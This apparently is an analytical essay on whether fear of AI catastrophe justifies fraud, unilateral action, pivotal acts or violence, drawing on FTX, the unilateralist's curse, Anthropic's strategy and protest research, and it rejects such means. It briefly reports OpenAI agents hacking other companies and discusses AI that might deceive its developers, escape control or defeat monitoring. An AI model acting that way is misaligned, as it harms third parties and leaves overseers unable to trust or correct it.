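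His solution is that the fighters were defending their honour. An aggressor treats victims as mere objects. By fighting back, they show the aggressor, themselves and anyone watching that they are more than that, even if they die. Determined resistance almost always achieves this, so it meets the success condition after all. Yitzhak Benbaji and Statman defended this answer in *Against Moral Taint* (2021), where they call honour the best candidate for the interest that a victim protects in a hopeless case.

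Hereth thinks the answer fails whether or not people lose their honour by not fighting back. If they do, then victims of genocide or rape who did not resist have less honour than those who did, which is repugnant to say. If they don't, they have no need to harm anyone to protect it. Bowen, in *Necessity and Liability*, similarly asks why harming the attacker should be the best way to affirm one's worth when a harmless act might do. Kimberly Ferzan, in *Defending Honor and Beyond*, suggests that such resistance has expressive rather than defensive value.

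Helen Frowe accepts a version of Statman's answer but limits it. She argues that being treated as something that may be harmed is not as bad as actually being harmed, so honour justifies less force than the physical threat would. Bowen thinks the insult can be worse than the injury, as when a bigot flicks someone's ear out of contempt. Still, he agrees that when the victim could retreat, honour seems to justify breaking the attacker's leg but not killing him. If the same limit applied in Warsaw, the case that makes Statman's answer most attractive, honour alone might not justify killing the soldiers.

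Another response, which Buzar defends in *Do the Weak Have a Right to Fight the Strong?*, is to drop the success condition when a weak state's goal is survival. People who fear extinction from AI could say that survival is their goal too. Either response might seem to let them do harm even when they expect to fail.

Both responses, however, concern force against an attacker. Philosophers say that an attacker is liable to defensive harm, meaning he has no right against it in the circumstances. A bank's customers and a campaign's donors have done nothing to lose their rights. Someone who harms them needs a lesser-evil justification, which requires the good achieved to be much greater than the harm. A hopeless plan can't meet this standard because it prevents no greater evil. Even when the standard is met, the victims keep their rights, and many people think they are owed compensation. Some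 arguments for violence against AI companies depend on a separate question, which is whether the companies' staff count as attackers.

Defending one's honour does not justify breaking moral rules in an effort that will probably fail. Statman objects to aggressors because they treat their victims as "just items to be used". A thief who takes a customer's savings to fund a last attempt to prevent extinction treats the customer the same way. The theft may express the thief's courage, but the customer is not an aggressor, so stealing from them can't defend the thief's honour against one.

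Statman has gone further in discussing Michael Walzer's supreme emergency exemption, which allows a community facing destruction to deliberately attack innocent people. In *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, Benbaji says that Statman explains this exemption as a form of self-defence. He observes that most people would side with their own threatened community even if it were very small and the community threatening it consisted largely of innocent people. A pessimist can't easily extend this reasoning to AI, because it depends on a conflict between "us" and "them". When all of humanity is in danger, the people harmed belong to the community that the pessimist wants to save.

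### What happened at FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who committed the best-known fraud by someone who spoke in these terms, was not a pessimist. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. He said he wanted to get rich so that he could give the money away. His foundation made large grants for work on existential risks, including AI.

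Bankman-Fried was unusually open about his taste for risk. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the Earth and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said that, under some conditions, he would play it repeatedly. Cowen objected that he would end up with nothing, and Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead end up with something enormously valuable.

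He was accepting the position of a gambler who stakes the whole bankroll on every bet. After 50 rounds, the expected value would be about 2.7 times the starting amount, but the chance of having anything left would be about one in 400 trillion.

FTX had meanwhile let Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned, take billions of dollars that customers had deposited with FTX. The money went into investments, loan repayments, property and political donations. When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits in November 2022, FTX could not pay them and went bankrupt. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Kaplan found that customers had lost $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion.

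The bankruptcy managers later recovered enough to repay most customers in full, measured by what their deposits were worth in November 2022. Part of the money came from selling a stake in Anthropic that had risen in value. Customers who had held bitcoin still lost out, because its price had risen several times over by the time they were paid. Bankman-Fried appealed, arguing that Judge Kaplan had kept the jury from hearing evidence that customers could be repaid. Kaplan had rejected a similar argument at sentencing, comparing Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas, wins, and expects a shorter sentence for paying it back.

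It is hard to know how much Bankman-Fried's philosophy contributed to the fraud. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought rules against lying and stealing had no place in that view. But in messages to a journalist soon after the collapse, he seemed to say that much of his talk about ethics had been for show, though he later said he had meant something narrower. Many people commit fraud without an ethical theory, and he also had ordinary reasons to hide his losses, such as keeping his company and his reputation.

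The case does not refute consequentialism, since a careful consequentialist would have counted the customers' losses, the likelihood of discovery and the damage to every cause he supported. Those causes were damaged when the staff of his foundation resigned, organisations lost grants they had expected, and journalists questioned the whole movement. These are the second-order effects that Yudkowsky described in the bank robbery example. A movement that relies on its members to count such effects needs each of them to do so correctly, even under pressure and with a fortune to lose.

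Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the large funder Open Philanthropy, warned about this ten weeks before the bankruptcy in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (Karnofsky, 2022). He argued that trying to maximise something is dangerous unless one is sure it is the right thing to maximise. A person who cares only about how much money they can give away will sacrifice any amount of honesty for a slightly larger expected sum, because honesty has no value in the calculation. Someone who also gives weight to honesty, loyalty and the law will usually stop much sooner, even if none of those weights is exactly right.

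Karnofsky thought effective altruism had mostly avoided the danger, but only because its members had good judgement and disliked extremes. He thought the movement's ideas gave too little guidance, so he urged people to keep supplementing them with moderation and a variety of values. After FTX collapsed, he wrote that he would now be less reassuring about how well the movement avoided these problems and was not sure what to do about them.

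The argument from failure would not have stopped Bankman-Fried, because he thought his bets were good and didn't expect to fail. Christiano's test would have stopped him, because customers would not have deposited anything if they had known FTX would hand their money to Alameda. A plain rule against taking other people's money would have worked too, and he could have followed it without estimating any probabilities.

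## Acting without the agreement of others

A person can endanger everyone without stealing or lying. A scientist might publish research on a dangerous virus to help vaccine makers, or a country might try on its own to cool the climate. People who expect an AI catastrophe have considered larger steps of this kind. Some have argued that whoever first builds a safe superintelligence should use it to stop everyone else from building one. Others have founded companies to build the most advanced AI, hoping to do it more carefully than their rivals.

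### How good intentions can lead to a harmful act

Acting alone can go wrong even when everyone means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013; revised version published 2016), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas imagine several actors who care only about the common good, any one of whom can carry out a certain act alone. Each estimates the act's value with some random error. If they all follow their own estimates, the act happens whenever the highest estimate is above zero, even if the true value is well below zero.

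Suppose 20 groups could each release a powerful technology, and releasing it would do harm. Each group has a 5% chance of misjudging the release as beneficial. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that someone releases it.

| Groups able to act | Chance that at least one misjudges the act | Chance that at least three do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | – |
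| 5 | 23% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 64% | 7.5% |
| 50 | 92% | 46% |
| 100 | 99% | 88% |

These figures hold only if the groups make their mistakes independently. If all 20 relied on the same flawed study, they would mostly be right or wrong together, and the chance of a release would be closer to 5%.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions. The winner may have paid too much, because every other potential bidder thought the item was worth less. A group that is alone in wanting to act should likewise ask why nobody else has acted.

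Learning what other groups decided can greatly change a group's estimate of whether an act is good. Suppose an act is equally likely to be good or harmful, and that each group would approve of it 5% of the time if it is harmful and 20% of the time if it is good, because its benefits are hard to see. A group that approves of the act without knowing what others decided should think there is an 80% chance that it is good. If the group then learns that 19 others considered the act and rejected it, the chance falls to about 13%.

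*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly argues that a group can avoid the curse by making the correction, so the curse is not inherent in collective action. But the others' inaction is informative only if they knew about the option and could have taken it.

The unilateralist's curse is a particular danger for people who expect catastrophe. Suppose a drastic plan is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is above 90%. The people with the highest estimates will go ahead with it, even though most worried experts think the chance is far lower and would not carry it out.

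### What deference prevents, and what it blocks

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone. The simplest way to follow it is to share information. If the 20 groups pool their estimates and their errors are independent, the typical error shrinks by a factor of about 4.5. They could also vote, and the chance that a majority would misjudge the harmful release is about one in two billion, although shared mistakes would make it much higher in practice.

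Groups that work in secret may be unable to talk to each other, but each can still demand stronger evidence before acting. To keep the overall chance of a harmful release at 5%, each group would have to cut its chance of a mistake from 5% to about 0.26%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, each group would act only when its estimate was more than 1.15 standard deviations above zero.

A group can also defer to the majority, or to an institution such as a regulator, even when the group's own reasoning favours the act. Much like an ethical injunction, this protects the group from a mistake it cannot detect by thinking harder.

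Deference can also prevent good acts. Suppose 20 groups each independently have a 20% chance of recognising that an act is good. If any group may act alone, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. If they vote, the chance of a majority in favour is about one in 1,800. Requiring everyone's consent can block an act even when its benefits are obvious. If each group has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good treaty and any of them can veto it, the treaty fails 64% of the time.

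*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticizes how people bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the objection that much of what people now call progress came from dissidents whom their contemporaries would gladly have stopped. But many of those dissidents published an unpopular theory or opened an unusual school, and others could ignore them if they were wrong. The case for deferring to others is stronger when a mistake would be irreversible and would harm people who had no say, as with the release of a dangerous technology.

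### Pivotal acts

A pivotal act would end the danger from uncontrolled AI development in one step. The argument for one is that a careful developer cannot make the world safe just by being careful, because other developers will follow and one of them will eventually build an unsafe system. If the chance of that were 10% a year, it would be 65% over ten years. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that people who align a powerful AI must therefore use it to prevent anyone else from building a lethal one. He doubted that any AI weak enough to be safe without solving alignment would be powerful enough to do this.

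The danger he describes resembles the unilateralist's curse, since one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. But a pivotal act would also be one group's decision. If several companies each planned to act as soon as they judged their own AI safe enough, the first to act would tend to be the one that most overestimated its AI's safety.

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022) rejects the argument that the first group to build advanced AI must commit a "pivotal act" by forcibly shutting down the rest. He had heard this argument from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious. He accepts that AI could cause extinction and that a safe first system would not by itself stop a later, unsafe one. But long before the first group could shut down the others, he argues, it would probably have developed other surprising abilities. It could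 show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and they could help bring in regulation. In his view, people who think a pivotal act is necessary wrongly assume that technologists have to do everything themselves.

Critch also argues that a company does harm merely by intending such an act, perhaps for years before it can carry it out. It has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, which makes other institutions reluctant to work with it. As it grows, its staff become suspicious of newcomers who disagree with the plan. People who leave tell rival companies about it. The rivals fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they race harder and take more risks. If the company does acquire the power it wanted, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

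The act would be dangerous too, because the company would be relying on an AI that might be deceiving it. Critch wants humanity to have some way of shutting down an out-of-control AI in an emergency, but he doesn't think AI companies should plan or build it.

Several commenters thought he had missed the main disagreement. People who favour pivotal acts generally expect most institutions to ignore the danger, and one commenter wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another suspected that many supporters also think a pivotal act is unlikely to succeed, but consider regulation even less likely to work. A third rejected the choice between the two, arguing that any realistic strategy needs some technical and some political ability, and that a group with less of one needs more of the other.

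In a follow-up that June, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch similarly suggested that many people and institutions could change humanity's course together through a series of smaller steps. This would take more coordination than a single act, but he thought it might be more feasible and require less extreme risks.

Events since then support Critch more than his critics on whether evidence can persuade outsiders. By the end of November 2026, a few months after a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked other companies, the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and had signed an accord with AI companies on safety practices. A pessimist can still say that institutions are moving too slowly, since these measures are much weaker than a worldwide halt, but slow progress is a reason to bring institutions more evidence before deciding to act without them.

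### Building dangerous technology in order to make it safer

The founders of several companies thought that advanced AI was dangerous but that they should build it anyway, and so made a decision on everyone's behalf. No company is known to have attempted a pivotal act.

OpenAI began this way. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, later released in a lawsuit, Sam Altman doubted that anything could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. When OpenAI launched as a nonprofit that December, it wrote that a leading research institution should be able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI added that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI's abilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

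Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains the reasoning in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks the risk of disaster depends mainly on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll, so a careful company could lower it for everyone. Other companies could copy its published safety methods and would have to match its practices to attract good staff. The public could use its analyses of risk to hold the whole industry to account.

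Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his strategy, but rivals could check it against their records.

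He admits that the strategy has a drawback, since leading gives a company more influence but also speeds up the field.

Some invented numbers show how the two effects compare. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 20% without the new company. The company has a one-in-three chance of building the decisive system, in which case the risk is 12%. Otherwise a rival builds it, and the risk is 19% because the rivals have copied some of the company's methods. The average risk falls to 16.7%. But if competition from the new company makes everyone hurry and raises both risks by a fifth, the average returns to 20% and the benefit disappears.

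The benefit is smaller if the careful company is not careful enough. If its own system would carry a 19% risk, a rise of about a twentieth in everyone's risk would cancel the gain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz holds roughly this position. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he replies that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws others into both races. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, which makes this a poor trade. He also points out that, as Amodei concedes, a company can set an example from second place, though with less influence.

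Each new founder can also reuse the argument that someone less careful would otherwise lead. OpenAI's founders made it about Google. Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, started a rival, xAI, in 2023 and presented it as a safer way to build AI. Each founder can believe that the existing companies are too reckless, but they cannot all be more careful than one another. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, because the people most confident in their own caution go ahead, while those with more doubts stay out and have no say.

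### Joining a company that already exists

An individual who joins such a company bears less responsibility than its founders, because the company will exist either way. If a researcher turns down a safety job there, someone else will usually take it. The researcher's contribution is the difference between what the two would achieve, which may be large if their skills are rare and close to nothing if they are common. The same is true of the harm done by an engineer who makes the models more capable.

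The two kinds of work are also hard to separate. Alignment researchers at OpenAI helped develop a way of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. The method made models more helpful and less offensive. It also made chatbots good enough to sell, which brought more money into the race.

Employees can influence a company in ways that outsiders can't. They can work on the most advanced models, object before a release, and sign public appeals such as *Pacing the Frontier*. Journalists take notice if they resign in protest, as Jacob Coxon found. Amodei's recruitment story suggests they have some influence even before they start work. But Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a safety practice to help them get the job, giving other companies a false idea of its importance.

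These advantages last only as long as the employee is willing to object or leave. Salary, shares and friendships make it harder to conclude that the company is doing more harm than good. Someone who joins to improve safety should therefore write down beforehand what would make them resign, and show the list to a friend who works elsewhere.

### From promises to stop to promises to slow down

People who defended these companies could once point to their promises to stop. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle.

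By late 2026 Anthropic had weakened that commitment. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, complained that the third version of the policy dropped unilateral promises to slow down or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his other complaints, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answered that the company needed a flexible policy and that the spending was ordinary business for a company that has to stay at the frontier. He listed safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to Chinese companies and supporting a California safety law when regulation was unpopular. He also agreed that the company had handled some things badly.

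Both lists can be accurate. Amodei's theory predicts that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety, as his list shows, and stay in the race, as Calvin's shows.

Amodei has meanwhile become more willing to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) says the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He changed his mind because AI had started to speed up its own development, and because the attacks by OpenAI's agents convinced him that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

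His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and companies would agree on limits on the pace of progress, and the United States would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The other two are closer to the remedies for the unilateralist's curse, because they replace separate judgements with joint ones.

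Altman and Musk responded favourably to the call for a slowdown. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the call was gaining support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unrestrained race was the worst arrangement but asked whether the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown in which every company keeps its place would benefit Anthropic as the leader.

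The companies have taken some steps on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). On 30 November Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors do not seem to have expected the measures to cost it much.

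Anthropic once promised to stop alone if it could not show that its models were safe enough. It now accepts short delays alone and asks governments to impose longer ones on everyone. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says, however, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

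### What would show that the bet had paid off

The best outside evidence on Anthropic's results comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models as low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* pointed out that this was higher than the "very low" rating in the previous report.

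Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this claim for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

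This review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing. Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting criticism and letting METR publish it, which is what the race to the top is supposed to encourage. But the main finding weakens the case for the bet, because if the models are safe because they are weak, that safety will disappear as Anthropic improves them.

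METR had much more access for two assessments in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason may well be sound, but it shows a conflict in the strategy. Amodei wants Anthropic to influence the industry by sharing what it learns about risk, but competition gives the company a reason to keep some of that secret.

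The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that founding these companies was wise. Suppose the risk of catastrophe up to now was 5% if founding them was wise and 10% if it was unwise. Someone who began 50% confident that it was wise should now be about 51% confident.

Amodei's theory would have better support if rivals adopted an expensive safety practice after Anthropic did, and their own records showed that they did so to compete with it. Outside evaluators with employee-like access may become such a case, since the White House accord encouraged similar steps soon after Anthropic promised to take them. But the attacks by OpenAI's agents had already caused widespread alarm, and might have prompted the same steps without Anthropic's example.

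A change in METR's reasons would count for more than another rating of "low". The bet would look much better if independent evaluators studied a model capable of causing a catastrophe and concluded that it was safe because of its training and safeguards. They would need methods that had already caught deliberately planted faults. Cotra warns that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control.

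Anthropic must also gain more time than has been lost through its competition with other labs. Twenty-six waits of 14 days would add up to about one of the extra years that Amodei hopes for. If that competition had brought dangerous AI a year closer, those waits would only make up for it. Nobody knows how large that effect has been. A historian might later estimate it from rivals' internal plans, by checking how often they moved a release forward or raised more money in response to an Anthropic model.

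The hardest test would be a decision to stop. Amodei's promise to do so is difficult to check unless Anthropic says in advance what evidence would make it stop and who would judge that evidence. Its 2023 policy partly did this. If Anthropic published such conditions again, stopped when they were met and let a competitor overtake it, it would have done what its founders said made them different.

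## Protest, law-breaking and violence

Opponents of the AI safety movement sometimes say that anyone who sincerely expected AI to kill everyone would attack the companies building it. Several people repeated this charge in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects examples. One person told a campaigner to stop tweeting and bomb a data centre. Another thought it incoherent to believe that Altman would cause human extinction but reject using force to stop him. Mowshowitz calls the charge a trap, because it lets critics condemn the pessimists who accept its reasoning and ignore those who don't.

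### Lawful and unlawful force

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) argues that violence would not prevent the catastrophe. Yudkowsky wants a treaty that would gather the expensive chips used for advanced AI into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, and he accepts that governments might have to use force to uphold it. In a 2023 article for *TIME*, he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Some critics have treated this as a disguised call for terrorism.

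Yudkowsky replies that people can predict and avoid lawful force. Someone who pays their taxes knows that the state won't shoot them for tax evasion. Lawful force also comes from a few sources, such as a country or a city, whose rules people can learn, whereas anyone could be a private attacker. He admits that laws can be terribly unjust, but says people living under a bad law can at least find out how to stay safe. He wants Altman to fear only the force of law, including a law that would ban everyone from building superintelligence.

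Such a ban would have to hold everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people in California. Yudkowsky argues that stopping one person or company would therefore change nothing important. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy its chips. Blocking one coal power station slightly reduces global warming, but shutting down 5% of AI research would only slightly delay everyone's death.

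Being desperate doesn't make an act effective. Yudkowsky imagines a parent whose child has terminal cancer. Killing puppies won't cure the child, however certain the parent is of the diagnosis. He adds that people who taunt pessimists for being peaceful must expect violence by pessimists to help the taunters' own side, or they would be afraid to provoke it.

One commenter thought the puppy example would not persuade a potential attacker, who probably believes that Altman is helping to drive the race and that removing him would gain time. The criticism is fair, because Yudkowsky concedes that stopping some research might cause a short delay, and even very small improvements in the odds count under his own measure of dignity. His argument therefore also needs the claim that violence makes a treaty less likely. If a treaty is the only thing that can work, losing public support for it would hurt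 the odds far more than a short delay could help them.

The AI researcher David Krueger expected terrorism to help critics discredit the movement and to give governments a reason to crack down on dissent. He thought it could also lead governments to treat AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international cooperation much harder.

Mowshowitz says that violence would be immoral even if it worked. He thinks people dwell on its ineffectiveness only because that is the less obvious point. Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay were uneasy because arguing that terrorism wouldn't work seems to leave open what he would do if it did. Yudkowsky referred them to his 2008 essay on why good ends don't justify harmful means among humans.

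The ethics of self-defence also gives little support to an attacker. On Jeff McMahan's influential account, people lose their right not to be harmed if they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm. A convinced pessimist might say this of AI developers, but many developers sincerely believe they are reducing the danger, and nobody knows whether any one person's work will contribute to a catastrophe. If Yudkowsky is right that others would replace them, harming them would not remove the threat, so the attack would also fail the success condition. And an attack on someone's home endangers relatives, guards and neighbours who have no part in building AI.

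### When the state is not legitimate

Several commenters objected that force is not legitimate just because a state uses it. One argued that the English Parliament's war against Charles I drew its legitimacy from norms the king was violating rather than from Parliament's place in the state. The commenter added that states often use force capriciously, and that people with no other recourse can be expected to defend themselves. Others cited the American Revolution, whose leaders claimed to be defending rights English law already recognised.

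These examples show that rebellion can sometimes be legitimate, but they don't fit AI well. One participant suggested that political violence is useful only when people lack alternatives such as elections. Opponents of AI in democracies can vote, campaign and go to court, and they have had some influence. Yudkowsky told the people behind a proposed national ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from abroad. They later added limits on chip exports to countries without similar rules, and he was amazed that his words might have made a difference.

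Another reader asked what people should do if the technology companies' money prevents action through the law. Yudkowsky's argument implies that even if governments refuse to act, violence can't produce a worldwide ban, because only governments can enforce one.

### What the record of campaigns shows

Yudkowsky says that nonviolent movements are statistically more successful, especially in states with functioning police. The best-known figures come from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. In a 2008 article, which they expanded into the book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, they compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Most aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference largely to participation. Far more people will join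 a march or a strike than an armed group, and a large, varied movement is more likely to win over soldiers and officials.

Nonviolent and violent campaigns have both become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, compared with 8% of violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns had gone from being about twice as likely to succeed as violent ones to about four times as likely.

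Critics have questioned how researchers choose and classify the campaigns. Suppose 100 nonviolent and 100 violent campaigns begin, and 35 of each succeed. If 30 of the nonviolent failures collapse before anyone records them, the nonviolent success rate will appear to be 50%, although both methods succeed 35% of the time. Missing failures can also make violence look more successful than it is, because Chenoweth and Stephan took many of their violent campaigns from lists of wars, which leave out small armed groups that failed early.

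Many campaigns are hard to classify as either violent or nonviolent. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that most transitions to democracy had involved some unarmed violence, such as rioting or throwing stones. In their data on 103 undemocratic countries from 1990 to 2004, riots were associated with political liberalisation. A campaign that researchers count as nonviolent may therefore owe some of its success to people who used violence.

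One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* suspected that the belief that violence fails is biased. The commenter argued that violent revolutionaries who win either hide or justify what they did when they write the history, and that everyone in power has a reason to tell malcontents that violence fails. The commenter added that several members of the Weathermen, an American group that carried out bombings in the 1970s, later obtained sought-after university posts. Another replied that what matters is whether the group achieved its aims, which its former members' careers don't show. A third pointed out that the revolutions usually cited took place in states without functioning police, which Yudkowsky had already treated as a separate case.

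A single attack on an executive resembles terrorism more than it resembles a mass uprising. *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms, 2006) examined 28 groups that the US government had listed as foreign terrorist organisations. They had 42 policy objectives and achieved three, or 7%. The groups that achieved them mainly attacked military targets, and those that mainly attacked civilians achieved none of their objectives. The list leaves out movements that had won or disbanded long before, so the historical success rate could be higher, but the study gives no evidence that attacking civilians is a promising way to change a government's policy.

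These findings apply only loosely to AI. Toppling a dictator requires the police and army to stop obeying him, whereas a campaign for a law needs votes in a legislature. A treaty needs the agreement of rival governments, some of which don't answer to voters. Krueger acknowledged that it was unclear how such research applies to a narrower policy aim, but expected nonviolence to matter even more. That seems right for democracies, where frightening voters is a poor way to win them over. However, none of this research shows that peaceful protest could bring about a worldwide halt.

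AI protests are also far smaller than the campaigns Chenoweth studied. Chenoweth observed that hardly any campaign had failed once 3.5% of the population took part at its peak, and activists have often treated this as a rule. In the United States, 3.5% would be about 12 million people. Futurism reported that nearly 200 people demonstrated outside Anthropic in March 2026 to demand that it commit to a pause.

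### Protest and public opinion

A closer parallel is Omar Wasow's 2020 study of how Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 affected the news, speeches in Congress and elections. Nonviolent protests, particularly those that police or vigilantes met with violence, drew attention to civil rights and increased the Democratic share of the white vote in nearby counties by 1.6–2.5%. When protesters started the violence, news coverage and public concern moved towards crime and social control.

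Wasow tested whether the violence itself changed votes by using rainfall in April 1968, after Martin Luther King's assassination. Rain tends to keep people indoors, so it made riots less likely for reasons unrelated to how an area would vote. He estimated that the riots moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

Riots don't always have this effect. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found in 2019 that support for spending on public schools rose in Los Angeles after the 1992 riot, probably because the riot mobilised both Black and white voters. Many of those voters lived near the rioters and already knew about their grievances. People who oppose AI don't live together in an area where other voters know their grievances, so the national reaction that Wasow measured is probably a better guide for them.

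Experiments can isolate the effect of tactics, though they measure changes in opinion rather than in law. In six experiments published in 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people were less willing to support movements that blocked roads or vandalised property. This held for causes as different as animal rights and opposition to abortion. Nima Orazani and colleagues combined many such experiments in 2021 and found that reading about nonviolent protests made people more favourable to the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Reading about violent protests had an average effect close to zero, though the results were consistent with anything from a small gain to a modest loss in support.

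One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, who had reviewed this literature, was 90% confident that peaceful protests work, 80% confident that violent protests don't, and only 40% confident that violent protests backfire. Another commenter objected that journals are reluctant to publish evidence in favour of violence, and that successful violent groups may intimidate people into not calling them violent. Publication bias is a reasonable worry, but intimidation is less relevant to experiments on fictional or distant groups.

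The best evidence for extreme tactics concerns the radical flank effect, the effect of a movement's extreme members on support for its moderate ones. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested it in 2022 in two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, including property destruction and violence, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. After the group Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway in 2022, a survey of 1,415 people in Britain found that those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil had also become more supportive of the moderate group Friends of the Earth. The protesters wanted more support for climate policies, but the survey did not find an overall increase.

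Moderates can benefit in this way only if the public can tell them apart from the radicals. Krueger cites environmentalism as a warning. A few activists committed arson or drove spikes into trees, which injured people, and this was enough to bring the word "ecoterrorist" into use and make the whole movement seem more extreme than it was. For the same reason, he counts attacks on property as violence. He adds that they can escalate and that fires endanger people whatever the arsonist intends.

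Researchers have studied climate protests much more closely than AI protests, so campaigners against AI mostly have to rely on lessons from the climate movement. In *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement had benefited from using varied tactics, with some groups trying to change how the public thinks and others pressing for specific measures. Her advice covers lobbying, local campaigns and in-person protest, so a movement can use varied tactics without violence.

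### PauseAI and Stop AI

AI campaigners had already split over whether to break the law. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023, and the group rejects all illegal activity. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organisation, expelled Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter because they wanted to use civil disobedience. The two founded Stop AI in 2024. The group committed itself to nonviolence, but its members were willing to be arrested.

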